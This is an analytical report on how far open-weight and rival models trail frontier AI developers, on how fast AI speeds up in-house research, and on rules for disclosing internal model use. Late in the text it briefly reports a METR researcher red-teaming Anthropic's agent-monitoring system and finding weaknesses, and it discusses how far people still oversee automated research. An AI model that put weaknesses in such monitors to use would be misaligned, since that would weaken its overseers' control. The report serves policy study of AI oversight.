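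The difference in scores also suggests a lag longer than four months. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI measures the frontier's progress at 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover a similar distance, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. "Four months behind" is the most favourable of several reasonable descriptions of the same data.

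Cyber tests give similar results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated company networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

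The longer lag on longer tasks may matter for research, where an agent has to keep an investigation going for hours or days. But AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them and because it can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of cyber skill or lack of planning.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
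| Chinese and US models, ECI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, AISI's cyber tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The figures for Chinese models come from Epoch AI, and those for autumn 2026 from its *Open-weight models*. The rise from AISI's result to Epoch AI's later cyber result isn't a trend, because the two organisations used different tests.

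All these lags measure how long followers took to match an earlier frontier model, not how long they will take to match today's. A model that matches a four-month-old leader can still be far behind the current one. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

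*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on a different index, run by the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

### Seventeen leaders in 28 months

The leaders' closest competitors are one another, not open-weight developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have far more chips than open-weight developers do, and mostly keep their weights private. To see how close the three are, Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest ECI score at each moment. GPT-4 led for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

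Epoch AI's list counts models rather than companies, so it can make a company's lead look shorter than it was. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it and led for another 98. The list shows two separate leads, but OpenAI was in front for 194 consecutive days. The count also has no threshold for significance, so a model can take the lead by a difference too small to mean much. If Epoch AI counted only clear changes, several of the leads would last longer.

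A more serious limitation is that these comparisons rely on public scores. Epoch AI's list ends with GPT-5.5 Pro in the lead. The data also include an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but without an ECI score. Anthropic's staff had been using that model since February, so it could have been well ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro for months without appearing as a leader.

Private leads can also cancel out. If two companies each hold back models for four months, the gap between their public models roughly matches the gap between their internal ones. If only the leader does so, a competitor that seems four months behind is eight months behind. If only the competitor does so, the two may be level. Neither the measured lags nor the frequent changes of leader can rule out any of these cases.

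### The cost of catching up

Followers stay close partly because the training compute needed to match an ability that some model already has falls very quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates the rate of this fall, known as catch-up progress. Frontier progress, by contrast, raises the highest level that any model has reached.

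The author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index for models from 2023 to 2025. For each score level, the author kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and used a line through them to measure how fast the required compute fell. The median rate across score levels was a 16-fold fall per year. An average that gives more weight to the score levels the author trusted most was about 60-fold.

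The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. An earlier study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023 found about a threefold fall per year.

A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute has to wait for the required compute to fall tenfold, which takes 25 months if it falls threefold a year, 9 months at 20-fold and just under 7 at 60-fold. The measured lags of four to seven months suggest either that the high estimates are closer to correct or that followers train with more than a tenth of the leaders' compute.

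Comparing just two models can give an absurd rate of efficiency improvement. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscores xAI's Grok 4 with an estimated 86 times less training compute. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4, so the implied rate is about 3,000-fold a year. But the compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size, which would inflate the rate.

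Catch-up estimates also miss some of the compute. If a follower trains on Claude's answers, it benefits from chips that Anthropic paid for, but the estimate counts only the follower's own. Some of the 20-fold fall may therefore come from copying. This doesn't affect predictions of when followers will catch up, as long as they can keep copying. If the leaders withheld their models, the fall could slow.

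### Calendar lead and capability lead

A calendar lead is the time a competitor needs to reach the leader's present level. A capability lead is how much better the leader's model is. While progress is steady, either can be used to estimate the other. If the leader speeds up, the capability lead can grow even when the calendar lead doesn't.

Suppose every advance by the leading company reaches its competitor after four months. At the usual pace, the leader is ahead by four months of progress, or about 5 ECI points. If the leader then progresses three times as fast and its advances still take four months to reach the competitor, its lead grows to about 15 points, or a year of progress at the former pace. Tracking only the lag in months would miss this change because the lag is still four months.

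The next table starts with this leader progressing at three times the former pace, then varies the leaks or the pace. It gives the capability lead in months of progress at the former pace.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything leaks after four months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The delay before leaks grows by four months a year | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Leaks stop, and the competitor continues at the former pace | 28 | 52 | 76 |
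| Everything leaks after four months, but the leader's pace doubles every year | 21 | 43 | 86 |

The lead has a limit only in the top row. In the other rows, it keeps growing for as long as the trend continues. Growing secrecy alone would be enough to cause this, even if the leader never got faster. In the bottom row, secrecy doesn't contribute to the growth. The lead stays at four months on the calendar, but by the end those four months contain as much progress as would have taken more than seven years at the earlier pace.

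Even partial leaks can limit the lead. If the leader gains two months of progress on its competitors every month, and a sixth of its lead leaks out in the same time, the lead stops growing at 12 months, because the monthly leak then equals the monthly gain. If only a twelfth leaks each month, the lead settles at 24 months. A bigger lead gives competitors more to copy, so a constant difference in pace produces an unlimited lead only if the share that leaks keeps falling towards zero.

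The same arithmetic gives a much less dramatic result for Anthropic. METR estimates that the company is progressing at 1.9 times its former pace, so a four-month calendar lead would contain about 7.6 months of progress at the former pace. That is nearly twice the usual capability lead, but the lead would not grow further unless the pace kept rising or the leaks slowed.

### Whether competitors can keep up

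So far, the evidence favours the view that competitors stay close. Public leads have been short, and other developers matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months of its release. The main developers also use their own models for research, so they may speed up at similar times. A competitor that goes through the same acceleration four months after the leader will remain four months behind, even if none of the leader's methods leak.

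Open-weight models also give more developers tools that speed up research. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A developer without a frontier model of its own can use these models in its research and get some of the benefit that Anthropic's staff had earlier.

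The opposing argument is that the leading company has the most productive AI researchers and so extends its lead. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic, and they expect companies to make fewer models available to outsiders as internal use becomes more valuable. Unequal access to chips strengthens the argument. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026, it thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may already be widening.

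The two arguments partly concern different competitors. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips depends heavily on copying, so it would suffer most if the leaders stopped releasing their best models. A developer with about as many chips as the leader can run its own experiments, hire the leader's staff and probably find many of the same improvements by itself. A growing lag among open-weight developers would therefore be weak evidence that Anthropic was pulling away from OpenAI or Google.

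The strength of the feedback matters for both. If it stays below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a leader with steadily growing resources will settle into a faster but steady pace, and even slow leaks will limit its capability lead. Above the threshold, the leader could keep accelerating, like the company in the bottom row of the table. Competitors a few months behind might accelerate in the same way, but the capability gap would widen every year until the leader slowed down.

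## Getting the evidence developers do not publish

Whether a leading developer extends its lead over competitors depends on how much its models speed up its own research, and no developer publishes enough data to calculate that. A regulator, an investor or an invited evaluator could ask for the missing figures. Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up a wish list of data they think developers could feasibly measure and share. The biggest unknowns on the list are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how they divide research spending among inputs, and how much their models contribute to research.

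### A short request

The table turns these unknowns into five questions.

| Question | What it helps settle | A high answer | A low answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is algorithmic efficiency growing? | Whether the feedback sustains itself | At 10x a year, the calibration passes the threshold | At 1.5x, it falls far short |
| What share of research spending goes on staff? | How far faster staff mean faster research | At 50%, a 4x output speed-up makes research 2x as fast | At 10%, it makes research 1.15x as fast |
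| What share goes on experiments? | Whether compute holds the feedback back | Automated researchers would probably run short of chips | Extra researchers could achieve more |
| What share goes on running models for research? | How much a better model adds to research | Each new model matters a lot | The feedback is weak, however good the models are |
| What share of technical advances did AI make? | Whether models do real research | People limit progress less | Models mainly assist, and people still set the pace |

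To answer the first question, a developer would have to disclose how much compute it has used to train its models since 2024, which outsiders can only estimate roughly. It should also measure efficiency at more than one scale, because the results can differ widely and a developer could truthfully report any one of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

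The growth rate of efficiency is hard to interpret without the growth rate of research effort. A developer that doesn't want to reveal each input could report its total research spending and an index of the prices it pays. If spending triples in a year while prices fall by a quarter, research effort quadruples. If efficiency triples in the same year, the return to research is about 0.8. The developer would have to build the index itself, because the price of compute falls quickly and wages don't.

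The share spent on running models affects two steps of the calculation in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer doubles its staff, triples its experimental compute and uses 20 times as much inference compute for research, while efficiency triples. Staff take 30 per cent of spending. If running models takes 2 per cent and experiments the rest, research effort has grown 2.8-fold and the return to research is about 1.1. If running models takes 20 per cent, effort has grown 3.9-fold and the return is only about 0.8. But research effort then responds ten times as strongly to better models, so the feedback as a whole is about 7.5 times as strong. (The method assumes steady growth, so a company in the middle of such a jump should supply several years of figures.)

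For the last question, the developer should list the changes it adopted for its latest model, the measured gain from each, and who proposed and tested it. Counting the advances alone could mislead. If AI made 80 advances worth 0.1 per cent each and people made 20 worth 5 per cent each, AI made 80 per cent of the advances but contributed less than 8 per cent of the total gain.

A randomised trial would show what a more capable model adds better than any of these figures. A developer could give half its research teams the newest model and the other half an older one that scores five points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each point raises research output by 15 per cent, the rate needed for self-sustaining acceleration, the teams with the newer model would get about twice as much done. If each point raises it by 9 per cent, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, they would get about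 1.5 times as much done. With enough teams, the trial could distinguish between these two results.

### Proposals for reporting internal use

None of those questions reveals how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Charnock and colleagues make this one of their four priorities for disclosure, along with which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, what safeguards it applies, and what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

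These priorities suit someone judging safety. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave that question lower priority. Someone judging acceleration should ask it, to measure the company's head start.

Chan and colleagues are more concerned with how much of the research AI does and whether people can still oversee it. They propose 14 metrics and rate how feasible and sensitive each one is. One is a survey that a company would run whenever it made a major decision, such as launching a large training run. Staff would say whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. The answers would give direct evidence on whether models are starting to set the direction of research, which developers' published figures barely cover.

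Another metric is how researchers spend their time, as recorded by software. A shift from writing code to checking AI's work would be strong evidence of automation. The number of researchers is easier to obtain, and outsiders can partly estimate it from public profiles, but it is a poor measure of automation. AI can make each researcher more valuable until it can replace them, so a company may keep hiring while it automates.

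*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a single reporting standard that would work under California, New York and EU rules. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, a developer would update its report whenever something invalidated its published argument that internal use was safe. The developer would write a full report after a big jump in capability, but might need only a short confirmation after a quarter with little change. This saves work, but it relies on the developer to notice that its own argument has failed.

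None of this determines what should happen when a figure gets too high. Anthropic has a threshold for the pace of progress, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its automation metrics would trigger limits.

### What the law requires

Developers already have some legal duties concerning internal use. The table draws on Charnock and colleagues and on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which compares the rules as they stood in January 2026.

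| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk from it | The same | Signatories describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models |
| Regular reporting | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | A detailed report when a model goes on the market |
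| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Main weakness | Regulators get summaries, with no independent check | The same | Developers decide which changes are big enough to require a new assessment |

New York has since finalised its act, so some details may differ. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both state laws impose duties on companies for models they use "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word.

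The EU code comes closest to addressing the claim about successors. It lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Signatories must also describe how they plan to develop a model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI models.

These duties concern risk, and a developer could apparently meet them without disclosing how fast its research is going. Quarterly reports may also be too infrequent, since a developer progressing at three times the usual pace would gain about 11 index points between reports.

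### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

The code supports the EU's AI Act. Pistillo, who also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, calls it an open question whether the act applies to a model that never goes on the market.

The argument against coverage starts from the act's wording, which refers to companies that place general-purpose models "on the market". The act's definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, also exempts a company's own model if its use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights.

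The argument for coverage depends on the difference between a model and a system. The act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union". Under the same recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, permissions and access to code before it can do much research, and adding them makes it part of a system. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching "on the market" to include use inside a company.

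Even then, a system is exempt if its developer built it and put it into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow. But if regulators accept AI research as scientific research, the exemption could cover a model used only to improve its successor, which is the use that matters most here. A company would have more trouble claiming the exemption for a model that also writes its commercial software.

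The act also might not apply to a model that an American developer runs entirely in the United States. Pistillo argues that it could still apply if the company's European staff used the model's research output.

### Evaluators inside the company

Written reports are hard to check without access to the company, and regulators in other high-risk industries don't rely on them alone. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing.

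AI developers have allowed shorter visits. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk report published in May 2026. Pistillo notes that METR found these models were, on average, about two months ahead of the best public ones. At the usual pace of progress, that is about 2.5 index points. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

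In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

METR's 11-week review of Anthropic is the most detailed outside assessment since then, but it is weak evidence that either company has kept its promise. METR published the review in November, so the work must have begun by mid-September, and METR and Anthropic had probably arranged it before Amodei made the promise on 12 September.

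Anthropic's redactions in that review also show that access alone isn't enough. An agreement with an embedded evaluator should cover what the evaluator may see, what it may publish, and who decides on redactions.

### Accurate figures that mislead

Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports, because a written record can embarrass them later. A company can still give a false impression without saying anything untrue.

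A developer can change a definition, as Anthropic may have done when its figure for Claude's share of the code switched from counting merged lines to counting "contributions". Reporting at least one period under both definitions would let an assessor separate the real change from the effect of the new definition.

When a company's own model rates its work, outsiders can repeat some of the ratings. They could estimate the share of tasks that Claude leads, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, by rating a random sample of 200 tasks from Anthropic's automation index. That would be precise enough to distinguish the published 26 per cent from 13 per cent.

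Selective release is harder to detect. Chan and colleagues, who propose 14 metrics, warn that companies tend to share strong results voluntarily and may leave out weak ones. If a developer tracked all 14 and they varied only by random noise, about seven would rise in any given quarter, and publishing only those seven would look impressive. Assessors should agree on the list of figures and the publication dates in advance, so that a missing number is obvious.

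Estimates of how much research AI has automated can be biased in either direction. A company selling AI agents or its own shares gains from a high figure, while a company close to a safety threshold has a reason to prefer a low one. Researchers may also play down AI's part in an important decision to protect their own reputations.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private. A breakdown of computing use could reveal a new training run to competitors long before the model is released. Details of how a company uses its models could reveal profitable methods, and details of its safeguards could help attackers. Publication might also speed up the race between developers, because a company that saw a rival move its chips to automated research could feel compelled to do the same.

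The usual reply is that the public needs only a summary and that a regulator or auditor can see the rest in confidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, secure document systems and delayed publication, all of which have precedents. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures and publish industry-wide totals.

Industry totals would protect companies less than they seem to, because the field is small. If four developers devoted an average of 20 per cent of their research compute to agents, one that devoted 8 per cent could calculate that the other three averaged 24 per cent. A total also can't show whether a particular developer is accelerating.

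Most of the information in the short request needs little protection. A growth rate for algorithmic efficiency shows how well a company's methods work but not what they are. For AI's share of technical advances, the public needs only the percentage, though an auditor would have to see the list of advances. The spending shares are more sensitive, but companies could give them to a regulator in confidence.

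Confidential reporting can't remove every reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may worry less about its competitors than about what the regulator will think. A company whose staff no longer review most changes to its training code would worry about this no matter how securely it sent the report.
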